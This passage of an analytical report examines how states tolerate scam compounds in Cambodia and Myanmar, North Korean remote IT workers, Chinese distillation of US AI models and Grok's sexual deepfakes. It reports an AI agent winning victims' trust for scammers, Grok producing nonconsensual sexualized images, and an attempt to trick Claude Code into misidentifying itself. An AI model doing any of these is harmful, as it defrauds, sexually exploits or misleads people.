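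The money usually leaves as cryptocurrency and passes through a chain of accounts before someone can spend it. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that more than $75 billion moved through scam-linked accounts in four years. The chain ends in ordinary-looking businesses. One Prince Group official whom the United States has accused of laundering was known in Hong Kong as a wine distributor.

### AI inside the compounds

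OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes fraud networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, translation and impersonation. The company's broader report from the same month, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), found that such groups were adding AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it. For example, a worker who speaks only Chinese or Amharic can use AI translation to write to a pensioner in Ohio.

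OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers a fake dating agency in Cambodia that targeted young Indonesian men. People typed some prompts by hand, while an automated chatbot handled other conversations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes another Cambodian network that ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated the police. These reports cover only the accounts that OpenAI caught, so they can't show how common such use is or how much money it brought in.

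Compounds also use deepfakes, but there is less evidence about them. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that victims seldom get a video call, and that when they do, the company uses either face-swapping software or a hired stand-in. UNODC reported in 2024 that mentions of deepfake content aimed at criminal groups had risen by more than 600 percent on the online platforms it monitored. This figure covers discussion and advertising, so it does not show how many face-swapping tools were sold. Cloned voices are even harder to count. UN News (2026) describes a couple in Melbourne who lost over $2.5 million to a man with a British accent and a good command of financial terms. The voice could have been software-generated or that of a British accomplice.

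Gressel and colleagues tested part of the question of whether AI could replace the workers altogether. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with a human and an AI agent set up to text like one, believing that both were people. The volunteers trusted the agent more (p = 0.007) and did what it asked 46 percent of the time, against 18 percent for the human. The sample was small, and the experiment covered only the building of trust, not the theft. But in a Myanmar operation of about 300 people that the researchers mapped, 87 percent of the staff did nothing except find victims and win their trust. If software took over all of that work, about 39 people would remain.

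That would remove outsiders' main advantage in these cases, which is that they can see the compound. Content filters are unlikely to make up for the loss. Three widely used ones flagged none of the romance conversations that the researchers gave them, because each message looks harmless by itself. OpenAI's July investigation fits this finding, since it began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI passed its own evidence to other companies and to the authorities, but such evidence can lead to an arrest only if the host government wants it.

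### The Prince Group

In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi with running forced-labor scam compounds in Cambodia. The United States also sanctioned his conglomerate, the Prince Group, and seized more than $15 billion of its cryptocurrency, more than the official estimate of Americans' total losses to the region's scam centers in 2024. The company, which had close ties to the Cambodian government, rejected the accusations.

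Chen stayed free for almost three more months. In January 2026 Cambodia arrested him and sent him to China, where he was born, although he had become a Cambodian citizen. China's police ministry then gave his associates until February 15 to surrender in return for lighter punishment. In April Cambodia also extradited Li Xiong, a former chairman of the payment company Huione Pay, at China's request.

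*US issues more sanctions against Prince Group scam center affiliates* (Greig, 2026) reports that no details of Chen's case in China have become public and that his whereabouts are unknown. China has executed several scam bosses in the last two years, so having his case handled there was hardly a lenient outcome. But it may have been convenient for his protectors, because a trial in the United States could have produced public testimony about which Cambodian officials he dealt with. Chinese prosecutors may know who those officials are, but they have no reason to publish the names.

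The group still had assets after losing its chairman and cryptocurrency. On November 5, 2026, the Treasury sanctioned four more people and 41 companies in its third round of sanctions against the group. It said executives had evaded the first two rounds by moving assets to shell companies, relatives and assistants. One official, Chen Bo, had transferred properties and businesses in Japan and Cambodia to his wife and another Cambodian before the United States sanctioned him. On November 19, the Treasury added Zhao Hui, the tenant who had paid Chen for protection, and two companies Zhao chaired. In these cases, sanctions trail the movement of assets by about a year.

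### The case that Cambodian officials protected the compounds

The US State Department's annual trafficking report moved Cambodia to Tier 3, the report's lowest rank, in 2022. A country's ranking can't be used to identify who protected a particular compound, so Amnesty International's site-by-site work is more useful for that purpose.

By June 2025, Amnesty had identified 53 scam compounds in Cambodia. Radio Free Asia's *Amnesty accuses Cambodia of ‘gross failure’ to stop rampant abuses* (2025) reports that police or soldiers had visited 20 of them without ending the abuses, that 18 had apparently never been investigated, and that only two had closed after the state intervened. By the end of April 2026, ten months into a national crackdown, Amnesty's list had grown to 86 compounds. Amnesty found evidence that the authorities had entered 24 of these during the crackdown.

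Amnesty based its figure on news reports, official statements, survivors' accounts and videos, and it acknowledges that police probably visited some sites without anyone publicizing it. The government claimed more than 250 interventions by April. Both figures could be right if most of the raids hit places not on Amnesty's list, but then police would have passed over many of the best-documented compounds in the country. Officials could settle the matter by publishing a full list of the sites they raided, but they had not done so as of late September (CNA's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026)).

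How police conducted the raids is more telling than how many they conducted. In July 2025 police brought a photographer to a compound in the mountains of Mondulkiri province and detained 149 foreigners. Two captives from Venezuela and Colombia later told Amnesty that they had been in a part of the compound that police never entered. They recognized people in the news photographs. When Amnesty's researchers watched the site later that year, guards were still at the gates.

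Eight survivors said that guards or managers told them the police were coming and moved them out. Two described being driven across Cambodia in early 2026, from a compound that the police were about to raid to one near the Thai border. One of them said that a car with military plates led the way. Someone must have warned the managers, but a single bribed officer could have done so, and the military plates reveal little about who gave the orders. These accounts are good evidence of local corruption but weak evidence of a national policy.

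The casino permits suggest that more senior officials also tolerated the compounds. In December 2025 and January 2026, during the crackdown, the national gambling commission approved plans for at least 16 casinos that Amnesty had linked directly to known compounds. Carelessness seems a less likely explanation because the government had ordered the commission six months earlier to keep scams, torture and trafficking out of licensed casinos. Officials responded in April that they would use Amnesty's information to continue their investigation.

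By 2023 police knew of a compound on Bokor Mountain, on land that the state had awarded to a hotel company for ecotourism. The company said it had leased the plot to another firm, which had since left. From January 2025, captives at a second compound on the same land were sending out requests for rescue. The state was clearly able to send police up the mountain, and it did so that August, after the death of a young South Korean made headlines abroad. Three men told Amnesty that they remained captive at the second compound until November.

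### The government's answer

Cambodia's government denies that it tolerates the compounds. Chhay Sinarith, the senior minister in charge of the crackdown, called Amnesty's report "selective, one-sided, and lacking full understanding of the realities on the ground" (AsiaOne's *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (2026)). He added that the gangs are transnational, adapt quickly and design their operations to evade police. His description of the gangs is accurate, and the provincial police who raided Bokor in February admitted that they might have had too few officers for the job.

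The government has also taken substantial action against the compounds since July 2025. Associated Press' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026) gives the official totals up to August 20, 2026. Police had investigated 793 suspected locations, raided 624, and detained nearly 30,000 suspects, 3,477 of whom were placed in pretrial detention. A new law on online scams carries sentences of up to life in prison. By June, officials had revoked the licenses of 25 casinos. On August 27, the minister told foreign diplomats that no large compounds were left.

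Official deportation figures are inconsistent and hard to use. In February officials reported deporting more than 110,000 foreigners. In April the government counted 13,039 deportations since January 2025, along with 241,888 people who had left voluntarily. The February figure presumably included some people who had left voluntarily, but nobody explained the difference. During the crackdown the authorities arrested or continued to prosecute at least four journalists, which makes the figures harder to check independently.

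Deporting workers without taking their statements also loses potential witnesses, since someone who has spent a year in a compound can often identify its managers and the policemen who visited them. The government says it screened everyone to separate victims from perpetrators, but none of Amnesty's 73 interviewees had been recognized as a victim of trafficking, and many people in their position had to pay fines for overstaying their visas before they could go home.

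Independent observers now agree with the Cambodian government that it has closed most of the large compounds. Mark Taylor, who used to run an anti-trafficking program in Cambodia, said in August that confidence in the claim of total eradication was "severely misplaced", but in September he accepted that most of the large ones had been closed. He still complained that the government had done comparatively little to punish the business and political elites who protected the gangs and profited from them, according to ABC News' *Cambodia says it has dismantled scam compounds* (2026).

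The order that began the crackdown warned officials that they could lose their posts if they failed to act. Eleven months later, Khaosod English's *Cambodia vowed to fire officials who failed to stop scam centres* (2026) reported that it was still unclear who was being held accountable. The government's August statement listed legal action against "involved officials" among its successes. But in October, The Star's *Cambodia wants to shed its scam image* (2026) found that hardly any of the powerful people whom the United States had linked to the scams had been arrested. The main exceptions are Chen, Li and the tycoon Ly Kuong, whom police arrested in January, and all three are businessmen. Two leading members of the US Congress have called on their government to consider sanctions on Cambodian political figures, including Neth Savoeun, a deputy prime minister, over alleged links to scam centers.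 Their request doesn't prove the allegations against him, but a Cambodian investigation can't clear him unless it examines people more powerful than the landlords.

The raids complicate Cambodia's status under Byman's definition of a passive sponsor. They make its earlier inaction harder to excuse, because a government that searched 624 sites in 13 months could have searched some of them in 2023. They also mean that the government has mostly stopped tolerating the large compounds, though it still seems to tolerate the people who sold them protection.

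### Myanmar's armed groups

Myanmar's central authorities do not control much of the land where the compounds stand. According to the German broadcaster DW, the civil war has killed more than 100,000 people and made it easy for gangs to set up inside fortified sites. Many of these sites are in Karen State, on the Thai border, where armed groups hold the territory.

The US Treasury says that the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army, an ethnic militia in Myanmar, guards scam compounds, permits them to operate and has taken part in violence against the captives inside. On November 19, 2026, the Treasury sanctioned the militia's commander in chief, Saw Shwe Wah, and a colonel, Saw A One, who reportedly owns a plantation where scams take place. Militias also do some of the policing in the area. In February 2025, another armed group, the Karen Border Guard Force, raided KK Park, a compound in the border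 township of Myawaddy.

Myanmar's government may be unable to act against the compounds in Karen State, but Byman would excuse this only if the government wanted to act. The militias fit his conditions better than the government does, because they know about the compounds, could close them and choose to take the money. However, they are not governments, so other states cannot send them extradition requests.

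Penalties on Myanmar's central government would change little, because it would have to retake the territory before it could police the compounds. Sanctions on local commanders would reach the people who make the decisions, but those commanders probably keep little money in American banks. In Cambodia, the obstacles to policing were mostly political. The army didn't have to fight to reach the compounds, but raids threatened the income of well-connected people.

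### Which pressure worked

Greig writes that combined pressure from the United States, China and Thailand forced Cambodia to raid the compounds. The dates help separate the effects of each country's pressure.

Prime Minister Hun Manet signed the order for the crackdown on July 4, 2025, three months before the American sanctions, so the sanctions cannot have started it. The order came eight days after Amnesty's first report and about five weeks after Thai and Cambodian soldiers first clashed that year. *Cambodia's Scam Center Cleanup* (Quitzon 2026) also connects the international attention to the border fighting. Thailand then made the compounds part of the peace terms. The October and December ceasefires both required their removal before the two countries could resume joint management of the border. In December the Thai military bombed and occupied the crossing at O'Smach, where a compound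 stood. Most landlords probably fear artillery more than sanctions. However, Thailand was in a territorial dispute and would have had reasons to fight even without the fraud.

American and Chinese pressure better explains what happened to Chen. He had operated openly for years, and Cambodia gave him up within three months of the seizure. After losing $15 billion he presumably had less to offer anyone who protected him, so the seizure may have made tolerating him less rewarding as well as riskier. China's influence shows in where he and Li were sent. Unlike Russia, Cambodia handed over two of its own citizens, both naturalized, to China, whose people they had also robbed. The gangs stole from both Americans and Chinese, a mistake Russia's ransomware crews avoid, so their host could not turn to one power for protection from the other.

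Hun Manet gave an economic reason for the crackdown, telling AFP in February 2026 that the "black economy" of scams was "destroying our honest economy". It is plausible that he was worried about tourism and investment, since a country known for kidnapping foreigners will have trouble attracting either. But the compounds had been notorious since at least 2022, when an earlier crackdown fizzled out, and the damage to Cambodia's reputation did not lead to a lasting campaign then. The most likely explanation is that the border conflict and bad publicity started the raids, and that the seizure and Beijing's demands then made protecting the biggest operator no longer worthwhile. Cambodia faced all these pressures within about six months, a combination no government has managed to impose on Russia.

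### Smaller, or somewhere else

The trade in its old form has shrunk in Cambodia. Blue Dragon, a Vietnamese charity that helps trafficked people, reports that calls from victims have fallen drastically, although they have not stopped. Its report is better evidence than the official totals because the charity gains nothing from exaggerating the government's success. But a gang that moves a small group of willing workers into a rented house would not show up in the charity's figures, since those workers don't call for rescue. *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes signs that compounds were splitting into small operations, some of them in residential areas. Hun Manet has acknowledged that the syndicates are trying to split up in this way.

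Other scam operations have left Cambodia. Before the crackdown of 2022, buses carried workers from Sihanoukville to compounds near the Vietnamese border, and one survivor said her bosses were taking people to Myanmar. Gangs now move farther. UNODC found in July 2026 that enforcement had displaced operations without dismantling them, and that gangs were moving from countries such as Myanmar and Laos to East Timor, Pacific islands and parts of Africa. It calls this search for places with weak governance "jurisdiction shopping". American prosecutors say Chui Kok Wa, a Malaysian, fled Cambodia after a raid and opened a new scam center in Madagascar in the summer of 2026. They accuse him of stealing $516,695 from 74 cryptocurrency wallets before the authorities there disrupted the center.

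The half a million dollars in the Madagascar case is tiny compared with the Prince Group's fortune, so the case is compatible with a business that is shrinking as it spreads. No one can yet tell whether total losses have fallen, because UNODC's estimate is for 2025 and most of the releases and escapes from Cambodian compounds came between December 2025 and April 2026. UNODC expects the gangs to adopt AI agents that find victims, talk to them and help launder the proceeds, which would leave a gang with fewer workers to move when it next changes countries.

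## North Korean IT workers in China and Russia

North Korea has programmers take remote jobs at foreign companies under false names, and it keeps most of what they earn. Some of them work from North Korea. Most of the others live in China, and a smaller group lives in Russia. Nearly all of them answer to North Korean ministries, the army or the ruling party, so North Korea is the active sponsor. China and Russia are the host states, and they are tolerating another government's operation rather than a private gang.

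The fullest account of the scheme is *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other states use the team to track breaches of the UN sanctions on North Korea, officially the DPRK.

### How the workers get hired and paid

Workers first need an identity. Some forge documents, and others rent a verified account on a freelance site from its real owner. MSMT describes a team of 15 in northeastern China who lived in a clothing factory's dormitory. They pasted their own portraits onto images of Chinese identity cards they had found online, then looked up the cards' owners on LinkedIn and copied their work histories.

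The worker then applies for remote jobs, often several at once. According to IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a joint warning by several governments, workers increasingly send a stand-in to the interview or even to meet the employer in person. Any laptop the company issues goes to a helper in the right country, who may run a "laptop farm" of many machines. The worker controls the laptop from abroad. The salary goes to a helper's bank account, an online payment service or a cryptocurrency wallet, and the helper takes a cut before passing it on.

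Each team's manager expects at least $10,000 a month from every worker. Workers may keep as little as 5 to 10 percent. North Korea's state security ministry watches some teams to prevent defections.

Many employers get the work they pay for. One team in Laos kept an American software company as a client for eight years. In such cases, the main harm is that the fees help fund nuclear weapons and missiles. In 2022, another North Korean became a senior leader at an American start-up and commissioned work worth up to $250,000, some of it from his own colleagues.

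Other workers steal from the projects that hire them. In March 2024, a developer working on the online game Munchables took cryptocurrency worth $62.5 million, but the thieves had trouble laundering it and returned it the next day. Dismissed workers used to recommend another of their own false identities as a replacement. Since late October 2024, according to the security company Mandiant, they have more often threatened to publish the employer's source code or give it to a competitor.

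### What AI does for the workers

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) breaks down how North Korean workers used its model Claude. Building the visible parts of websites and apps made up 61 percent of the activity, other programming 26 percent, interview preparation 10 percent, and server-side development 3 percent. Anthropic judged that about 80 percent of the use was consistent with someone holding a job, so the workers needed AI more for doing the work than for getting hired. They also used Claude to write to colleagues and to understand workplace customs (one of Anthropic's simulated examples is a request to explain a smiley face).

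Anthropic concluded that these workers could not write code or communicate professionally without Claude. If so, AI has removed a bottleneck, because North Korea previously had to train its programmers for years at a few elite universities. But Anthropic judged the workers' abilities from their requests, and competent programmers also hand routine work to AI. IC3's alert a year later describes the workers as often highly skilled. Both descriptions could be accurate if North Korea has added weaker programmers to its established teams.

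Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026), which tracks the workers as Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet, describes how they create false identities. According to a summary of its findings in TechBriefly's *AI lowering barriers for large scale cyberattacks Microsoft says* (2026), the workers generate lists of names that suit a particular culture, tailor résumés to each job advertisement, swap their faces into stolen identity documents and disguise their accents with voice-changing software during interviews. MSMT reports that they also use websites that generate portraits of people who don't exist.

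In March 2026 Microsoft had seen only early experiments with AI agents. By October, Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) described growing use of AI by North Korean groups, some further along than others. The applicants have also started to seek non-technical jobs. TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes* cites the security company Huntress, which found them applying for work in healthcare, sales and marketing. AI may be part of the reason, since fluent English matters more in sales than in programming.

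None of this shows how much AI has added to the scheme's income. The eight-year contract began long before chatbots could write code, and MSMT estimates that income fell slightly in 2024, when such tools were already common. It might have fallen further without AI, since companies and prosecutors had become more alert.

### Counting the workers and the money

MSMT's member governments estimated that in early 2025, 1,000 to 1,500 of these workers were in China, 150 to 300 in Russia, 20 to 40 in Laos and a few dozen in Africa. Another 450 to 1,200 worked from North Korea. In 2023 a UN panel had put the number abroad at 3,000 to 10,000. The number may have fallen since, but the ranges are wide mainly because people who work under false names are hard to count.

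The same report puts income for 2024 at $350 million to $800 million, which is difficult to reconcile with its headcount. Its country figures add up to roughly 1,600 to 3,100 workers. At the average of $10,000 a month it cites, they would earn about $195 million to $370 million a year. For 3,100 workers to earn $800 million, each would have to make more than $21,000 a month. MSMT calls its headcount conservative, so the count probably misses some workers, but the upper income figure may also be too high.

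MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) gives a similar figure, $450 million to $800 million in 2025, for North Korean laborers abroad in all trades. Adding the two estimates together could count programmers living abroad twice. According to the later report, an average laborer in Russia brings in about $7,500 a year. An average programmer earns more than that in a month, which helps explain why North Korea values its programmers so highly.

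### A duty with a deadline

In December 2017 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2397, which required every member state to send home North Koreans earning income in its jurisdiction, and the officials who oversee them, by December 2019, with limited exceptions. Resolution 2375, from the same year, forbids new work permits for North Koreans unless a Council committee approves them. China and Russia did not veto either resolution, though as permanent members of the Council they could have.

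The rules had some effect at first. In 2019 Russia told the Council that it had sent home nearly two-thirds of its North Korean workers during 2018, and China said it had sent home more than half. MSMT thinks the deadline is one reason programmers now work from fewer countries, along with the pandemic and better facilities in North Korea.

China has continued to send North Korean workers home while admitting new ones. Some 10,000 to 20,000 laborers of all kinds left between 2023 and 2025, but about 10,000 arrived between January 2025 and January 2026. MSMT estimates that 20,000 to 70,000 are in China now.

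The case against China is strongest where another government identified the people involved. In 2024 one of MSMT's members told Beijing about four teams of programmers, and China has not indicated that it acted. It may have done so without saying, but that is harder to believe in the case of Yu Pu Ung, a North Korean banker in Shenyang. China received his addresses, passport details, bank account information and evidence of his transactions in 2024, yet he was still moving money for North Korea from Shenyang in early 2025. If MSMT's account is accurate, China knew about him and could have expelled him but did not, which meets Byman's conditions for passive support.

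China does act when it is the victim. In March 2025, Chinese authorities arrested a North Korean IT worker accused of stealing information about Chinese military technology. The arrest resembles Russia's selective policing of thieves, though this comparison is based on a single case. North Korean IT workers also sometimes target organizations in their host country. In 2023, one team fraudulently got work with a Chinese regional hospital network.

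According to the 2026 report, the Russian government created a student visa scheme to disguise North Korean laborers, of whom 15,000 to 30,000 were in the country at the end of 2025. One sponsor of these visas brought in hundreds of workers in 2024. The Sodeystviye Arts and Humanities College in Moscow planned to employ about 100 programmers, and a company in Vladivostok signed a ten-year contract for 25 more. If the report is right, Russia is directly helping workers it has promised to send home, which goes beyond passive tolerance. Russia also has more to gain than China, since some of the laborers build military drones for it.

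Even if China and Russia fully complied and sent the workers home, the scheme would not end. Programmers can continue from Pyongyang, where they may earn about as much; Chinese and Russian telecommunications companies have helped expand North Korea's internet capacity. But they would depend more on foreign helpers to find jobs and move money, which would give police in other countries more chances to stop the programmers.

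### The end of the UN panel

A UN panel of experts investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea until April 2024, when it disbanded after Russia vetoed its renewal in March. Particle.news' *U.S. Briefs U.N. on DPRK Sanctions Evasion* notes that China abstained. Eleven states set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) that October, according to the MSMT's *Joint Statement on the Report Covering DPRK Cyber and IT Worker Activities* (2025).

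MSMT can publish without Russian or Chinese consent, but its findings do not have the authority of a UN document. Its members are the United States and countries friendly to it, and it attributes much of its evidence only to an unnamed "Participating State", so outsiders can't check it. Some of the evidence came from independent researchers at 38 North, a website about North Korea. They found an unsecured North Korean server with instructions for animators who had fraudulently obtained work on foreign productions, and one of MSMT's members used their findings to locate a studio in the Chinese city of Dalian. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) calls MSMT's report one of the most comprehensive overviews of North Korea's cyber activities, although 38 North's own research is among the report's sources.

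North Korea's UN mission called MSMT's 2025 findings a fabrication and MSMT an illegal body with no link to the UN. Hou (2026), in *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*, reports that North Korea responded similarly to the 2026 report, calling it unlawful interference in its economic ties. North Korea is right that MSMT is not a UN body, though some news coverage describes it as one. But the duty to send workers home comes from the UN Security Council and applies regardless of who reports the breaches.

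Russia objects to the sanctions as well as to the people monitoring them. Its UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, defended the veto by arguing that the panel had come to repeat biased Western information and that the Council should regularly review the sanctions. China usually answers that it carries out the Council's resolutions and that pressure alone will not settle the Korean dispute. In December 2019, days before the deadline for sending North Korean workers home, the two countries proposed a resolution that would have dropped the requirement. The Council never adopted it, so the requirement still binds them.

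A deadline for the workers to leave is about as clear as a rule can be. In the decision rule given earlier, this clarity raises p, the chance that others blame the host, because they only have to show that the workers are still there. It does little to raise S, the penalty, when the host can veto any punishment by the Council. Russia could even abolish the panel that documented the breaches. Other states can impose their own penalties, but Russia has little left to lose from them, as with ransomware, and governments hesitate to punish an economy as large as China's over a few thousand programmers.

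### Countries that went after the helpers

The United States is a host state too, because some of the workers' helpers live there. In January 2025 American prosecutors announced charges against two Americans, a Mexican and two North Koreans living in China over a scheme to get remote jobs at American companies. American police could close a laptop farm, but they needed China's help to arrest the people using the laptops.

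Governments can use sanctions to name people whom the police can't reach. On October 28, 2026, the US Treasury sanctioned ten Russians and North Koreans, according to CBS News' *Treasury sanctions 10 North Koreans and Russians over IT worker fraud scheme*. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that two of the Russians are each accused of handling about $3.5 million in cryptocurrency for a North Korean company. Another target, Kim Ki Hyok, leads a team of programmers in Russia and has allegedly transferred at least $500,000 to North Korea.

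Several countries with less policing capacity than China acted within a year of MSMT's first report on the IT workers. Greig (2026) writes in *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* that Argentina began investigating a woman accused of laundering the workers' earnings and froze some assets. Pakistan opened a case against an alleged forger. MSMT also credited Vietnam and Laos with meaningful steps.

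Laos had been the largest known host of North Korean IT workers after China and Russia. Some of the programmers there left for China in late 2024, almost certainly on their way home. But another team had moved from Laos to Vladivostok in 2023 and was still working there in 2025.

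## Copied AI models and sexual deepfakes: when the host state denies the misuse

The argument over North Korean workers is about whether China and Russia obeyed a UN rule that they had allowed to pass. In two other disputes in 2026, the host government denied that there was any misuse to stop. American agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American AI models, and Chinese officials replied that the technique is normal. European authorities investigated sexual images of real people made with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, and American officials replied that Europe was interfering with free speech.

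### How one model learns from another

Distillation means training an AI model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger one, the "teacher". A company that owns both can train the student on the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next word, which carries more information than the chosen word alone. Outsiders who pay for access usually see only the finished text, so they send the teacher many questions, throw out the bad answers and train the student to imitate the rest.

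In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Reuters found the paper while reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, as reported in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is economic, because a team pays for a difficult answer once and can then reuse it.

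The student model acquires only some of the teacher's skills, and training it still takes advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who rely too much on distillation will have to wait for other people's breakthroughs.

### The charge against six companies

The American complaints go back to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data out of OpenAI's systems, according to Just Security. In a joint advisory on September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA formally accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

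American AI companies restrict access from China. The agencies allege that the six got around this through "transfer stations", a gray market of resellers that hide their customers' identities. The six also bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share, and their software switched to another route whenever one was blocked. Some of their questions were meant to draw out a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it produces before an answer. MiniMax also tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

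Some details in the advisory can't be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, but R1 had already come out in January. DeepSeek may have used the newer models for later versions. The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. These errors don't refute the main charge, but they make the rest of the list harder to trust.

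Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and the agencies call it "a legitimate and useful technique". But OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids it without permission. If someone breaks these terms, the company can close the account or sue for breach of contract. Its claim is weaker against a laboratory that bought the answers from a reseller and never agreed to the terms. Copyright helps little, because American law protects works by human authors and a chatbot's answer may not have one. Trade secret law might cover hidden reasoning that someone extracted from a model with deceptive prompts, and buying accounts under a false identity might be fraud. American officials told Chinese regulators in July 2026 that some of the activity could amount to intellectual property theft, a narrower charge than the advisory's.

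### Beijing's two answers

When the White House made a similar accusation in April 2026, the Chinese Embassy in Washington called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials instead defended distillation as a standard way to develop AI and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters. They made no concrete commitments.

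The embassy denied the facts, while the officials in Chengdu mostly argued that the facts were not objectionable. The officials' position is easier to defend because Chinese researchers have published papers about training on the outputs of American models.

The Chinese government also encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. The documents that Reuters reviewed contain no instruction to companies to distill American models specifically. But an earlier Reuters review, published in AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train AI for China's defense. If the army's own researchers did this, the state was doing it, not just tolerating it.

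It is unclear how much distillation has helped China. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three were anonymous and had an interest in the answer. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, says distillation is part of the reason for China's progress, which is closer to the second view.

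The three agencies infer from the "sheer scale" of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' work. The scale shows how much the companies wanted the data, but it doesn't measure how much the data helped them. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion tokens of American output would be less than a tenth of one percent of that. Even so small a share could matter, though, because a few thousand well-chosen answers can teach a model a skill. A proper test would train the same model with and without the American answers, which only the Chinese companies can do. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at blocking distillation (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). If he is right, Chinese models should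 start to fall behind.

### Sexual images made with Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X, Musk's social network, could post a photo of a real person and ask Grok to undress them. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December and found people in "minimal attire" in 53 percent, mostly women, according to Computer Weekly. Many such images would be legal, since a picture of someone in a swimsuit isn't a crime in most places, but others were clearly illegal. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of 23,000 or more sexual images of children from a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

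X first limited the feature to paying users, which the British prime minister's office called "insulting" to victims, according to LBC. In mid-January it announced it had stopped the tool from putting real people in revealing clothing. The company said Grok's operating principle is to obey the laws of each country. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that the change relied partly on blocking by location, and that on January 15 people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still make images of real people in swimwear.

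The British regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later. It is examining whether X did enough to assess the risk, limit the spread of the images and take them down. In February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app, because the Online Safety Act covers what users share with each other but mostly not what a chatbot makes for one person. Sharing an intimate image without consent was already a crime in Britain, whether or not AI made it. From February 6, it was also a crime to create or request one without consent.

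When Ofcom answered a freedom of information request early in the year, it had not issued a notice of a breach to X or xAI. By October it had gathered its evidence and was deciding whether X had met its duties. It had also found that some users who had not verified their age could see pornography on X, which then changed its systems. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) also cites a Reuters finding that Grok was still making sexualized images even when users wrote that the subject had not consented.

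The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26 and had not finished it by early December. Vergnolle, who has studied X's legal filings, found that X's three annual risk reports to the EU never mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle thinks X had to assess Grok because Grok is part of the service or closely tied to it. A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs more rules when it hasn't enforced the existing ones.

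France has gone furthest against Musk personally. Its investigation began in January 2025 with a complaint about X's algorithms, and prosecutors later expanded it to cover suspected complicity in spreading sexual images of minors, sexual deepfakes, and a Grok post that allegedly denied the Holocaust, a crime in France. They searched X's Paris office in February 2026 and summoned Musk for April 20, but he did not appear. Investigating judges took over the case on May 7, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Musk had called the original accusations "politically motivated".

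### Washington's response

In January the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, signalled he was ready to support a ban on X. Sarah Rogers, an under secretary at the US State Department, responded that "nothing is off the table" if he went ahead. The Washington Examiner's *US issues stark warning to UK over potential ban of Musk's X* cites a report that the department was considering barring British officials from traveling to the United States. Speaking only for herself, Anna Paulina Luna, a member of Congress, said she would move forward with a bill to sanction Starmer and Britain.

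These threats were meant to prevent a ban on X, not to shield people who make sexual deepfakes from punishment. Brussels Signal (2026) reported that the House Judiciary Committee conceded Britain had "legitimate concerns about child safety" but objected to using them as a pretext for shutting down political debate. A ban was also fairly unlikely, because Ofcom would need a court order to block a site and did not expect to take this step routinely. Techdirt's *State Department Threatens UK Over Grok Investigation* (2026) calls the American objection hypocritical, because the United States had passed a law to ban the Chinese-owned app TikTok. The criticism is fair, but the United States could still be right that banning a social network restricts speech.

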